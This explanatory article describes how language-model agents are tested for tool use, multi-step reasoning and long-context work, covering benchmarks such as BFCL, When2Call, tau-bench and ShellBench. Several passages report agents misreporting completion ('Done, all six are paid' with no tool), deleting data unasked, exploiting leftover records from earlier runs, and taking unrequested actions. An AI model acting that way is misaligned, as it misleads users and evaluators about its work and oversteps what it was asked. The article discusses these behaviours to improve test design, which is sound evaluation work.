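# How to evaluate a language model's tool use, multi-step reasoning and long-context ability as an agent

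## What an AI agent is and how a test of one works

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces text. An AI agent is a language model together with software that lets it act, for example by searching a mailbox, running a program or changing a record in a database. The model requests an action, the software carries it out and returns the result, and the model chooses its next action based on the result, in a repeating loop. Companies already use agents to write code, research questions and answer customers, and they want to know how often an agent gets the work right before they rely on it. Grading an agent's answers is not enough, because it can report success when it has done nothing. Much of an agent's work depends on using tools, reasoning over many steps, and finding and using information in a long input.

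### Tokens, tool calls and the loop

Language models read and write text in tokens. A token may be a word, part of a word, a single character or a punctuation mark. As a rule of thumb, 100 tokens make about 75 English words, according to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*.

The context window is the maximum number of tokens that a model can take into account at once. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, it includes the instructions, every message so far, the descriptions of the available tools, everything the tools have returned and the text the model is now writing, including any reasoning before its answer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* documentation lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* overview lists one of a million, or roughly 750,000 English words. But Anthropic warns that accuracy and recall fall as the window fills, an effect that developers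 call context rot.

On its own a model can only produce text: it can write an email but cannot send one. Developers get round this by giving it tools, which are named functions, each with a description and a list of the arguments it takes. The model can then respond with a tool call, a structured request to run one of those functions with particular arguments. OpenAI's *Function calling* uses a weather lookup as its example. When a user asks about the weather in Paris, the model produces something like this:

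```
{"name": "get_weather", "arguments": {"location": "Paris"}}
```

The developer's code looks up the weather and returns a result, such as a temperature of 25 and the unit C, which the model turns into a sentence for the user. The model never runs the function. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the model receives only the developer's description of the function and the result the code returns. If the result is vague or wrong, the model can check what happened only by making another call.

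The weather question takes one round trip. Most work takes many, and the agent loop is that round trip repeated:

1. The software sends the model the user's instruction and the tool descriptions.
2. The model responds with one or more tool calls.
3. The software runs them and adds the calls and their results to the conversation.
4. It sends the whole conversation back to the model, which responds again.

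The loop continues as long as the responses contain tool calls for the software to run. It usually ends with a final answer, but Anthropic lists other endings, such as a refusal or a response that hits its length limit. An evaluator therefore cannot assume that the agent finished the job just because a run (one attempt at one task) ended.

### The model and the harness

Developers call the software around the model the harness, or sometimes the scaffold. It runs the tool calls, manages what stays in the context window and controls when a run ends. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes a harness that developers can build into their own products. It uses the same loop as Claude Code, the company's programming agent. Harnesses differ in ways that affect the result. For instance, when a conversation nears the window's limit, one harness may replace the older part with a summary while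 another deletes old tool results, so two agents built on the same model can be working from different text.

So a test score reflects both the model and the harness. In *A Survey on Evaluation of LLM-based Agents*, Yehudai, Eden and colleagues (2026) complain that most agent benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) don't separate the two, and they ask for experiments that vary one while holding the other fixed. Occasionally the source of an improvement is clear without such an experiment. Anthropic reported when it introduced Claude Fable 5 that earlier Claude models had struggled to play the video game Pokémon FireRed even with harnesses that supplied extra tools, whereas Fable 5 finished it from screenshots alone with a minimal harness. The harness had become simpler, so the improvement must have come from the model. When a new model is tested with a more elaborate harness, a higher score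 could come from the model, the harness or both.

### An example: the March invoices

Suppose someone asks an agent to find every March invoice over $500 in their mailbox and enter each one in a spreadsheet. The mailbox holds 1,200 messages. The agent has five tools, which let it search the mail, open a message, read an attachment, add a row to the spreadsheet and read the spreadsheet back. If a message and its attachment take 1,500 tokens on average, the whole mailbox takes 1.8 million. That won't fit in a context window of one million tokens, so the agent has to choose what to read.

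The trajectory of a run is its full record, with every message, tool call and tool result. A successful one might go as follows.

1. The model works out what the instruction requires: an invoice dated in March, whatever day the email arrived, with a total above $500. It plans to search, then read, then write. (Multi-step reasoning.)
2. It searches for March messages that contain the word "invoice". The tool returns the first 20 of 38 matches, and the model makes a second call for the rest. (Tool use: the arguments must be right, and the model must notice that the first result was incomplete.)
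3. It opens the 38 messages and their attachments. One attachment produces an error, so the model tries again and gets the text. (Tool use. These calls are easy, but they leave about 57,000 tokens in the context.)
4. One message promises an invoice dated March 31 "in the next few days". The model infers that it may have arrived in April, searches the first week of that month and finds it. (Multi-step reasoning: a result has changed the plan.)
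5. Another message, from March 24, corrects an earlier invoice. The supplier should have charged $450. The model must locate the original, which it read some 30,000 tokens earlier among dozens of similar documents and which asked for $540. (Long-context retrieval.)
6. It concludes that the corrected invoice no longer qualifies and drops it from the list. Six remain. (Multi-step reasoning.)
7. It adds six rows to the spreadsheet, copying each supplier, invoice number, date and amount from messages scattered through the context. (Tool use and long-context retrieval.)
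8. It reads the spreadsheet back, sees the six rows it intended and writes a closing message. That message contains no tool call, so the loop ends. (Tool use, and some reasoning to compare the rows with the plan.)

The three abilities are hard to separate in this task. If the spreadsheet ends up with a seventh row, for the $540 invoice, the model may have failed to connect the correction with the original, which is a retrieval failure. Or it may have found both amounts but failed to draw the right conclusion, which is a reasoning failure. The spreadsheet would look the same either way. Early mistakes also affect the final result. An agent that stops at the first 20 search results can leave out invoices even if it does everything afterwards correctly.

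### The parts of a test

Tests of earlier language models usually consisted of a prompt, a response and a rule for marking the response. According to Yehudai and colleagues, the first tests of tool use mostly required a single step, with the necessary arguments spelled out. Mind2Web, a 2023 benchmark for agents that use websites, had models predict the next action on stored web pages, so a wrong click had no consequences. WebArena, from the same year, put agents on working websites, where a wrong click leads to the wrong page and the agent has to recover. SWE-bench, also from 2023, gave models real problem reports from public software projects and ran automated tests on the repaired code. Agent tests have since moved further towards long tasks like those that trained professionals do. Judgements about safety depend on such tests, since nobody can tell whether a model has reached a worrying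 level of ability without testing for it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the outside evaluator METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

An agent test has five parts: a task, a set of tools, a starting environment state, a grader and a score. Developers use different terms, and some call a run a trial and a trajectory a transcript. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a 2026 request for comments from the US standards institute NIST, says consistent practices are only beginning to emerge.

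The task is the instruction plus a definition of success. "Every March invoice" needs such a definition because a reasonable person could take it to mean invoices that arrived in March. The tools determine what the agent can do, and both their number and their quality matter. If the invoice agent has a tool that extracts all invoice totals at once, it no longer has to do most of the long-context work.

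The environment state is the contents of the databases, files and accounts that the tools can read or change. Here it is the mailbox and the spreadsheet, and an evaluator has to set both to the same starting point before every run. If six rows from an earlier run are still in the spreadsheet, the next agent will find its work already done. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* reports that Claude gained an unfair advantage in some internal tests by examining the record of code changes from previous runs.

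Some tests add a simulated user, a second language model that plays the customer. In ThinkingBox, a testing system with 507 business tasks, the simulated user has details such as a booking reference and reveals them only if the agent asks. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* describes this as a way to test whether an agent gathers the information it needs. The invoice task doesn't need a simulated user unless the evaluator wants to see whether the agent asks which date counts.

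The grader is the script, person or model that decides whether a run succeeded. The score summarises these decisions, most simply as the percentage of runs that passed. The same agent can pass a task once and fail it the next time, so evaluators usually run each task more than once. They also have to decide how to score partly correct work. Anthropic recommends partial credit, arguing that a support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to process the refund has done better than one that fails immediately. That is sensible for a developer who wants to see progress, but a bookkeeper might reasonably count five invoices out of six as a failure, because someone now has to search the mailbox again for the sixth.

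### Kinds of grader

The simplest grader compares the agent's answer with a stored one. This is fast, cheap and repeatable, and it suits questions with one short, unambiguous answer. But it checks only what the agent wrote, and it rejects correct answers in an unexpected form. Anthropic describes a grader that marked "96.12" wrong because the stored answer was "96.124991…".

A check of the final state looks at what the agent changed. In Microsoft's example, a hotel guest wants a quiet room. The agent looks up the reservation and confirms that it has added the request, but the special-requests field in the booking record is still empty. Someone grading the conversation might pass this run, but a script that compares the record with the expected one will fail it. This is the most dependable automatic method for an agent whose job is to change things, but it covers only the records that the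 evaluator thought to include. It can also penalise a good solution that nobody foresaw. In a flight-booking test, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected solution, and Anthropic notes that the run counted as a failure.

Some requirements cannot be checked by looking in a database, such as whether the agent explained a decision clearly. For these, evaluators often give a second language model a rubric, a written list of criteria, and have it judge the response. A judge model can accept many different wordings, but it costs more than a script and can give different verdicts on the same response. Evaluators need to compare its verdicts with human experts' verdicts before they trust it. If the judge reads only the agent's report, it cannot detect that the report is false.

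Suppose that the invoice instruction also asks for the total, which is $8,214.50, and for a mention of any invoice that a supplier corrected. The rubric asks whether the closing message gives a total and mentions the correction. The three graders would then treat five runs like this:

| What the agent did | Exact match on the total | Check of the spreadsheet | Judge reading the closing message |
|---|---|---|---|
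| Entered the six rows, gave the total and mentioned the correction | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Sent the same message but entered no rows | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Entered the six rows and mentioned the correction, but gave the total as "about $8,200" | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Entered the six rows and gave the total, but left out the correction | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Did everything right, then deleted the invoice emails without saying so | Pass | Pass | Pass |

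Only a check that also covers the mailbox would catch the deleted emails. Yehudai and colleagues observe that standard benchmarks rarely test whether agents follow rules on matters such as data privacy and access. They want future benchmarks to penalise agents that complete a task through forbidden actions.

In practice, evaluators combine methods. Microsoft compares the whole database with its expected state, then asks a judge model only whether the response tells the guest that the room preference is subject to availability. Both Microsoft and Anthropic advise against requiring particular tool calls in a particular order as a general rule, because agents find valid routes that the designer did not anticipate. An invoice agent that searches supplier by supplier may do just as well as one that searches by date. The route matters when the task itself requires or forbids an action, for instance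 if the user has told the agent not to open messages from her doctor. Reading a message may leave the mailbox and the spreadsheet unchanged, so the evaluator would have to look for the violation in the trajectory.

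## Testing individual tool calls

Checking the invoice agent's final spreadsheet can't show which of its dozens of tool calls went wrong. A smaller test covers one decision at a time. The evaluator gives the model a request and a list of tools, then compares its response with an answer key, often without running any tool. This shows whether the model picks the right function, fills in the arguments correctly and makes no call when no tool fits.

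The standard test of individual tool calls is the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, or BFCL, which a team at UC Berkeley maintains. Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, explain that such a test was slow to appear because it is hard to check automatically whether a call is valid. According to the team's software page, Gorilla's *Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, the first version covered calls in response to a single request. The second added functions and requests from companies and open-source contributors, the third added conversations of several turns, and the fourth added web search, memory and sensitivity to format.

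### How BFCL checks a call

BFCL's software parses each call into an abstract syntax tree before grading it, because comparing calls as plain text would fail many correct answers over an extra space or a different order of named arguments. The function name is at the top of the tree, and each argument is a branch with a name and value. The tree omits punctuation and spacing. The grader then compares the tree with an answer key, which gives the correct function and a list of acceptable values for each argument.

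The simplest cases offer one function and need one call. "Multiple" cases offer several functions, of which the model must choose one. "Parallel" cases need several calls at once, and "parallel multiple" cases combine the two. *Switchcraft* (Agarwal, Namyar and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a parallel case in which the user wants the sales tax on purchases in Chicago, Sacramento and Portland. None of the three calls depends on another, so their order doesn't matter. According to *Reasoning through Exploration* (2025), the scoring is all or nothing, so two correct calls out of three earn no credit.

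Models sometimes leave out calls. *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents* (2026) compares three models with different training data on the 200 parallel multiple cases. The models made the wrong number of calls, usually too few, in 5.5%, 10% and 36% of cases.

### A search with the wrong dates

Suppose that it is April 10, 2026, that the prompt includes this date, and that the user asks for every March invoice over $500. The test covers only the agent's first search of the mailbox. The model responds with this call:

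```
{"name": "search_mail", "arguments": {"query": "invoice", "start_date": "2025-03-01", "end_date": "2025-03-31"}}
```

A tool call may be correct except for the year. BFCL's error-analysis script checks for faults in a fixed order, listed in *Live API-Bench* (2025), and reports the first one it finds.

| Check, in order | Result for this call |
|---|---|
| Can the software read the output? | Pass |
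| Is the number of calls right? | Pass |
| Does the call have a name and arguments in the expected format? | Pass |
| Does the function exist in the tool list? | Pass |
| Is it the right function? | Pass |
| Are all required arguments present? | Pass |
| Are there no extra arguments? | Pass |
| Does each argument have the right type and an acceptable value? | Fail: neither date is in the answer key |

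Only the last check catches the mistake. Running the call would not have revealed it, because the mailbox would have returned real invoices from March 2025 without an error. A check of the finished spreadsheet would have failed the run, but only after the agent had opened all those messages.

Mistakes with dates are common. *PluginEval* (Xu, Julius and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 3,000 requests in Chinese and used a judge model to sort the failures by type. Wrong dates and times were the most common argument error for every model, affecting 8% to 10% of requests that needed a tool. Human reviewers agreed with 88% to 93% of the judge model's verdicts on argument errors.

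The answer key in the date example would have been unfair if the prompt had not included the current date, because the model would have had no way to know the year. Agarwal and colleagues found this fault in ConFETTI, another set of function-calling tests. In one case, the user wants to fly on December 25 and the key requires December 25, 2023. They clarified the dates in 85 of the 506 entries and corrected the key itself in 71.

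Or suppose the model gets the year right but searches from March 1 to April 7. This search is better than the expected one because it would also find the late invoice, but the call fails the test if the answer key allows only March 31 as the end date.

### Correct calls that the key rejects

Agarwal and colleagues reviewed calls that BFCL's checker had rejected and found that it repeatedly rejected correct calls for several kinds of reasons. It failed a book search because the model listed the two keywords in the opposite order. It failed another call for leaving out a page number of 0, although 0 was the documented default, and it treated "15 June" and "15th June" as different dates. The team wrote a more tolerant checker and ran both on the same answers from GPT-5.3-chat. On BFCL's 2,351 single-turn cases, the new checker accepted 67 calls that the old one had rejected and rejected six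 that the old one had accepted, which raised the model's score from 84.1% to 86.7%.

That is a modest correction, but the old checker did far worse on data it wasn't built for. On xLAM-60K, a set of 60,000 function-calling examples, the same model scored 17.4% with the old checker and 82.3% with the new one. Much of the trouble was technical; for instance, the old checker stopped with an error whenever an argument was a nested object. An evaluator who uses BFCL's checker for in-house tools should therefore read a sample of the rejected calls before trusting the score.

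The new checker accepts some differently worded text if a small language model rates it as similar enough to the answer key, so it can accept a phrase that is similar but wrong.

### Conversations of several turns

For multi-turn cases, BFCL runs the model's calls in small simulated environments, such as a file system, a messaging service and a stock-trading account. It doesn't match each call against a key, because more than one route can be valid. In one conversation, the user asks the agent to add Omega Industries to a watchlist and later to buy 150 shares at the market price. The agent has to look up the price, $457.23, before placing the order, though an order with an invented price would be equally valid in form.

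Within a turn, the agent works in its usual loop, up to a limit of 21 calls in Agarwal and colleagues' tests. The turn passes if the environment ends in the same state as after the reference calls and the agent's results include every result of those calls. An agent can still pass if it makes a bad call, reads the error message and corrects itself, which is impossible in a test that stops after one call. Across eight models, between 12% and 45% of the correct turns included at least one failed call. Those shares may be inflated because the harness required a tool call in every response and seven of the models kept making calls until they reached the limit.

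These scores are less informative about how an error affects later turns. Agarwal and colleagues restored the correct history before each turn, so no mistake could carry over. In BFCL's own scoring, a conversation passes only if every turn passes, so an agent that corrects its mistake one turn later gets the same zero as an agent that never notices it. Tests of complete tasks, such as τ-bench, score the outcome instead.

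Comparing states can also produce wrong verdicts. For *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026) had three experts review 200 tasks from version 4 of BFCL that MiniMax-M2.7 had attempted. The experts disagreed with the official verdict on 40 of them. In a batch of 50 multi-turn tasks, BFCL's grader marked 25 as failed, 20 of them because of a mismatch in the environment state. In some of these, the agent had left out a required action. In others, it had completed the task, but the final state differed in punctuation or in a field unrelated to the request.

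No outsider has confirmed the one-in-five figure. *Forethought* (2026) describes what appears to be the same review, with three annotators and about 89 hours of work. It does not claim that the annotators were independent of the development of the system it presents, and it says that nobody independent has audited their corrections.

### Version 4 and its scores

The web search part of version 4 has 100 questions, which the model answers twice, once with short extracts in the search results and once without. The memory part has 155 questions and three kinds of memory store. The model first fills the store, then answers questions about its contents. The format sensitivity test measures whether accuracy changes when the same task comes in a different format, and it doesn't count towards the total score.

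EvalScope is a separate testing tool that runs the benchmark. Its documentation, *BFCL-v4*, gives the weights for the total score and the results of a trial run of the model Qwen-Plus on ten cases from each subcategory. The trial is too small to measure the model, but it shows how the scores combine into the total.

| Category | Cases | Weight | Qwen-Plus in the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search and memory ("agentic") | 665 | 40% | 35.8% |
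| Multi-turn conversations | 800 | 30% | 37.5% |
| Single-turn, user-contributed ("live") | 1,351 | 10% | 85% |
| Single-turn, the original set ("non-live") | 1,150 | 10% | 85% |
| No suitable tool ("hallucination") | 1,124 | 10% | 95% |

The total is 0.4 × 35.8 + 0.3 × 37.5 + 0.1 × (85 + 85 + 95), or 52.1%. The model got 85% right in the single-turn categories, but anyone who read only the total would conclude that it gets about half its function calls wrong. Most of the weight is now on fewer than a third of the cases. The total can also fall for reasons unrelated to the model. Any category the evaluator skips counts as zero, and the web search scores can all be zero if the account with the outside search service runs out of credit.

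Xu and colleagues tested four models from 2026 on BFCL, their own PluginEval and two older function-calling benchmarks. They report plain accuracy, so their figures are not interchangeable with the BFCL leaderboard's weighted totals. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models.

| Model | BFCL | PluginEval | APIBench | NexusRaven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 74.9% | 68.2% | 70.6% | 82.8% |
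| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.2% | 67.8% | 72.1% | 86.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 73.7% | 64.3% | 64.4% | 66.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.6% | 52.1% | 70.9% | 82.6% |

The top three models on BFCL are 1.2 percentage points apart, which is less than the 2.6 points that GPT-5.3-chat gained from a better checker, so I would not rank them on that basis. The order also changes between benchmarks. DeepSeek V4 Pro beats GPT-5.4 on the first two and loses to it on the others. Scores also depend on the mix of cases within a benchmark. When Xu and colleagues raised the share of easy cases in PluginEval from 40% to 60%, every model's accuracy rose by 14 to 22 points.

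### Deciding whether to call at all

BFCL's irrelevance cases offer the model a tool that doesn't fit the request, and the model passes if it makes no call. In an example from EvalScope, the user wants the area of a triangle and the only tool calculates body mass index. Models tend to fail when the tool seems related to the request, as when one used a lawsuit search to answer a question about traffic laws in Texas. A model that never called anything would score 100% on these cases, so the result means little without the scores on cases that do need a call.

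The larger weakness is that the grader doesn't check what the model does instead of calling a tool. Suppose the user tells the invoice agent to pay the six invoices. The agent has no payment tool and should say so. If it replies "Done, all six are paid", it still passes under BFCL's rule because it made no call.

When2Call is a benchmark designed to fill this gap. Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara (2025), in *When2Call*, distinguish four responses: answering directly, calling a tool, asking the user for missing information, and saying that the available tools can't do the job. They started from user-contributed BFCL questions that can't be answered without a tool, and had a language model produce up to three versions of each:

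- The original question, for which the tool call is correct.
- A version without one required detail, for which the model should ask a follow-up question.
- A related question that the tool can't answer, for which the model should say so.

The test set has 3,652 questions. A direct answer is always wrong, because the model would have to make it up. For models with public weights, the evaluator computes the probability the model assigns to each of four prewritten responses, one of each type, and counts the most probable as the model's choice. For other models, a judge model sorts freely written responses into the same four types.

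The published results are for models from 2024 and are now of historical interest, but they show that the two tests measure different things. GPT-4o scored 83.8% on BFCL's irrelevance cases and 61.3% on When2Call. xLAM 7B, a small model built for tool calling, scored 79.8% and 42.7%. Llama 3.1 70B preferred a tool call in 57% of the cases where the prompt offered no tools. The testing firm Artificial Analysis still uses the benchmark, giving it a 10% weight in its Decision Index v2.1, which covers models that choose from fixed options.

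Training a model to avoid unnecessary tool calls can also make it skip necessary ones. When Ross and colleagues added When2Call examples to the training of a model with four billion parameters, its score on that benchmark rose from 47.8% to 67.8%, but its accuracy on BFCL cases that need a call fell from 57.9% to 51.7%. A different training method made this drop smaller. More recent models still make both kinds of error. On PluginEval, Claude Opus 4.6 missed a necessary tool in 14% of requests and GPT-5.4 in 34%, while both made an unwanted call in roughly 30% of the cases that needed no tool. Those cases are hard by design, so the rates should be lower in everyday use.

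### Picking a skill from a large collection

Most of these tests give the model a few tools, but real agents may have hundreds of tools or skills. A skill is a set of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, for a particular kind of work, such as editing spreadsheets. At first the agent sees only each skill's name and a short description, and it opens the full text if it judges the skill relevant.

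Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Lost in Implicit Routing*, tested the effect of adding more skills to the collection. They took 82 tasks with a known set of useful skills, kept those skills installed throughout, and added up to 1,000 irrelevant ones from a public skill market. Three models with public weights (GLM-5, Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5) ran every task three times in each condition. In a separate test, the same models received the task and the full list of skills but only had to name the ones they would need.

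| Irrelevant skills added | Useful skills opened during the task | Useful skills named when choosing was the only job | Tasks solved in at least one of three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.6% | 98.4% | 51.6% |
| 100 | 53.3% | 88.7% | 49.4% |
| 1,000 | 27.4% | 73.9% | 38.6% |

With 1,000 irrelevant skills, the agents opened no skill in 51.6% of runs, up from 9.3%. They rarely opened a wrong one. Choosing a skill became harder even as a separate task, as the third column shows, but performance fell much more when the models had to choose while working on the task.

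Much of this doesn't show up in the success rate. With 100 extra skills, the agents opened far fewer of the useful ones but solved almost as many tasks, because they often succeeded without them. Claude Opus 4.6, tested on only 37 of the tasks, solved 64.9% with no extra skills and 62.2% with 1,000, while the share of useful skills it opened fell from 81.3% to 30.9%. An evaluator who looks only at completed tasks could conclude that the skill system works well when the agent is mostly not using it.

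The content of the irrelevant skills' descriptions seems to hurt the agent more than the length of the list, though the evidence comes from a subset of only ten tasks. Liu and colleagues gave the agent 1,000 irrelevant skills and replaced their names, descriptions and file locations with meaningless placeholders of about the same length. The share of useful skills opened rose from 18.6% to 63.9%. Telling the agent to consider skills before starting work helped less, raising the share to 44.6%.

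A separate selection step worked better for task success. A model first picks up to five skills from the list, and the agent then sees only those. With 1,000 irrelevant skills, this brought the share of tasks solved back to 51.6% and cut the text the agent had to read from about two million tokens per run to half a million. But the agent can't use a skill that the first step left out, even if it turns out to need that skill halfway through the task.

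The irrelevant skills in this experiment were a random sample, and none duplicated a useful one. A company's own collection is more likely to contain near-duplicates, such as three slightly different skills for processing invoices, one of them out of date. To test that case, an evaluator would have to add near-duplicates and record which one the agent opens.

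## Testing tool use in complete tasks

An agent can make valid calls and still fail the task. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) describes a customer who wanted to exchange two items from one order. The agent made a valid call to exchange the first item, but the shop allows only one exchange per order, so the second item could no longer be exchanged. A test that stopped after the first call could have marked it correct, but a test of the complete task checks the result of all the calls together.

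### A customer, a policy and a database

τ-bench (or tau-bench) comes from Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents. It began with two imaginary businesses. The shop has 500 customers, 1,000 orders and 115 tasks. The airline has 500 customers, 2,000 reservations and 50 tasks. In each, the agent gets a written policy and a set of tools that read or change the company's database. A simulated user plays the customer, following a hidden instruction about who it is and what it wants. It sees the agent's messages but not its tool calls.

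The tools enforce some of the policy. If the agent tries to use a payment method that isn't in the customer's profile, it gets an error. Other rules exist only in the written policy. For example, the airline's baggage allowance depends on the passenger's membership and cabin, but the booking tool accepts any number of paid bags the agent enters, so an agent that misreads the allowance gets no warning.

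In one retail task, the simulated customer is Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only one of these, she prefers whichever saves more money, but she wants to know both amounts. An agent could handle it like this:

1. It asks for her name and postcode and uses them to find her account.
2. It reads the order, which has been delivered, and sees that the bottle cost $54.04.
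3. It looks up the other versions of the bed and the chair and calculates that exchanging both would save $41.64.
4. It sees in the policy that a customer can return or exchange items from a delivered order only once. It tells Mei that she has to choose and gives her both amounts.
5. Mei chooses the return. The agent asks her to confirm, then calls the return tool with the order number, the bottle's item number and her credit card.

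The grader checks two things. The final database must be identical to the one that this single return would produce, and the agent's messages must contain "54.04" and "41.64". Each check gives a 1 or a 0, and the score is one multiplied by the other:

r = r_action × r_output

So the agent can look things up in any order, but it scores zero if it exchanges the bed and chair, or if it returns the bottle without mentioning $41.64. It still gets full marks if it returns the bottle without asking Mei to confirm, even though this breaks the shop's policy. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that a run can pass without being fully correct.

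Grading is quick and needs no judge model, but the tasks take a lot of work to write because each must have only one correct outcome. If Mei's instruction didn't say which option she preferred, two agents could both follow it correctly and leave the database in different states. To find ambiguities like this, Yao and colleagues ran each retail task more than 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo and inspected the ones it rarely or never passed. They missed some defective tasks, many of which Sierra has since corrected.

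In a 2024 experiment, Yao and colleagues removed the policy from the prompt. GPT-4o's airline score fell from 33.2% to 10.8%, but its retail score fell only from 61.2% to 56.8%. The retail rules are close to common sense, so a model can often follow them without reading them. A high retail score is therefore weak evidence that an agent will follow a company's more unusual rules. An evaluator can run the same check on an in-house test.

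### When the customer has to act

In the original τ-bench, only the agent can change anything. *τ²-Bench* (Barres and Dong, 2025) adds a telecom company whose customers have their own tools. If a customer's phone has no data connection, the agent might be able to check the account, but only the customer can change the phone's settings. The agent has to work out what is wrong, tell the customer what to do and find out whether it helped.

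Barres and Dong also had agents solve the problems without a customer, and scores were significantly higher. If an agent can fix the fault when it controls everything but not when it has to guide someone else, the problem is probably its communication rather than its reasoning about the fault.

### Rules that the agent has to find

By 2026 leading models regularly scored above 80% on the airline, retail and telecom tasks, according to Sierra's *τ-knowledge*. In March 2026 the company released τ³-bench, which adds banking tasks and a version of the test for voice agents.

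At the bank, the agent doesn't get the policy in advance. It has to search 698 documents on products and internal procedures, about 195,000 tokens in total. The agent can't use some of its tools at first and learns of them only from the documents. *τ-Knowledge* (2026) calls these discoverable tools. There are 97 tasks, and a script grades all but one of them without a judge model, according to *Learning on the Job* (2026). On average, a task needs information from 18.6 documents and takes 9.5 tool calls.

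In one task, a customer disputes a transaction and also wants a higher credit limit. The policies for these requests affect each other, so the agent has to find both and carry out the steps in the right order. Later the customer makes a claim that contradicts the policy, and the agent has to reject it. If the agent misses a step or takes one out of order, the database ends up in the wrong state.

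When the benchmark came out, the best model, GPT-5.2, passed 25.5% of the tasks. The whole document collection would fit easily into a context window of a million tokens, but reading everything would probably not be enough to solve most tasks. Even when the researchers gave the agents exactly the documents they needed, the best score was only about 40%. Sierra's *τ³-Bench* announcement concludes that finding the information is only part of the difficulty. The agents also misunderstood what they read or failed to act on it correctly.

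By May 2026 GPT-5.5 had reached 37.4%. Some of that gain may have come from the test setup, since the later tests ran every model at its highest reasoning effort and let it choose between keyword search, search by meaning and a command line.

Sierra also found that GPT-5.5 made about nine searches per task, against 19 for GPT-5.2, but with more precise queries. Strong agents searched again whenever the customer brought up something new, while the weakest searched once at the start and relied on those results. Many models completed the task correctly and then did something extra, such as filing a fraud dispute when the customer only needed a new card. The benchmark fails those runs because it compares the whole database.

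### The same tasks by phone

*τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) turns τ²-bench tasks into live calls in which both sides can speak at once. The simulated caller may have an accent, interrupt the agent or call from a noisy café. The tasks and final checks stay the same, so researchers can compare the scores with those of text agents.

| Agent and conditions | Tasks passed, March 2026 |
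|---|---|
| Text, with reasoning | about 85% |
| Text, without reasoning | about 54% |
| Voice, clear audio and no interruptions | 31–51% |
| Voice, realistic audio and interruptions | 26–38% |

The voice figures cover three products, from OpenAI, Google and xAI. Failures often came at the start of the call. If the agent mishears one letter of a name or an email address, it can't confirm the caller's identity, so it can't complete the rest of the task. A company that tests its agent by text and then connects it to a phone line could therefore get much worse results than the test suggested, even if the agent understands the policy perfectly.

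### More applications and messier records

Each τ-bench task takes place inside one company's system, while Toolathlon's 108 tasks span 32 applications and 604 tools. Toolathlon tasks take about 20 turns each, and scripts check the results. MCP-Bench gives agents requests that don't name the tools required. It is named after the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. VAKRA's questions require both tool calls and a search through documents.

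Two other benchmarks deal with problems from the invoice example. In AppWorld, agents write code that operates nine simulated everyday apps, and a run also fails if it changes anything it wasn't asked to change, such as by deleting the invoice emails. AutomationBench has 600 business tasks in 47 simulated apps, with misleading records planted among the real ones. Both descriptions come from *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026), which compares 26 earlier benchmarks with its own.

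### Everyday tasks in ShellBench

ShellBench, which came out in November 2026, tests what people ask personal assistants to do, such as checking a bill, planning a trip or replying to a clinic. Koc and colleagues started from more than 10 million requests by users who had agreed to share them. Software grouped similar requests, and GPT-6.1 Sol wrote a short scenario for each of 233 common types. Developers then turned the scenarios into tasks, and four other people reviewed each task. The original requests are private, so outsiders can't check how well the 100 final tasks represent them.

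The median request is only 43 words long, but the agent has to deal with a median of 188 files, including emails, calendars, receipts, chat logs and saved web pages. Some of the files are out of date, and some workspaces contain phishing emails. Ten tasks have their own test scripts. For the other 90, a judge model opens the files the agent created or changed and checks them against a rubric. Of the 721 criteria in the rubrics, 340 concern correctness and 381 concern safety, meaning that the agent must avoid a harmful or forbidden step. A run passes only if it meets every criterion.

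Koc and colleagues tested 12 models in five harnesses at three levels of reasoning effort, with three attempts at each task. One model didn't run in one of the harnesses, which left 53,100 runs, or 531 per task. GPT-6 Astra came first with 62.5%, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 61.9% and GPT-6.1 Sol with 61.4%. The average differences between harnesses were much smaller than those between models.

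Results were similar on *EverydayBench* (2026), a separate benchmark with a strict pass rule. The best two of 23 combinations of model and harness each passed 42 of its 77 everyday tasks (54.55%). Across all combinations, 32.3% of runs passed.

### Choosing a restaurant

In one ShellBench task, the user wants a dinner spot for Zainab that evening after work. The agent has 180 files to work with and has to write a short note that recommends one place, rules out the near misses and names the exact files it used to decide on budget and timing.

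Most of the requirements are in a group chat. There will be four people. Priya can't eat shellfish, including shrimp paste, and Nathan can't eat sesame. They want to spend about what they usually do, which is £35 to £38 each according to the receipts. Zainab leaves Shoreditch, in east London, at 6:20 and has to be back online by 8:45.

| Restaurant | What the files show |
|---|---|
| Marlowe Bistro | A saved web page lists it as open until 10 pm, but an email from that afternoon says it is closed for a private event. |
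| Baan Thai, Bloomsbury | Its curry paste contains shrimp, and its house dressing contains sesame oil. |
| Baan Thai, Battersea | It has the 7:15 table that Zainab saw online, but it is the more distant branch. |
| Cicoria Supper Club | It goes over the usual budget once service fees are included. |
| Kesar Kitchen, Clerkenwell | It has confirmed a table for four at 7:15 and noted both allergies, and Zainab has a voucher for it. |

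Of the 531 runs, 522 gave the right answer, Kesar Kitchen, but only 152 runs passed. Another 331 met every criterion except naming sources, so they scored zero, the same as a run that recommended a closed restaurant for four people.

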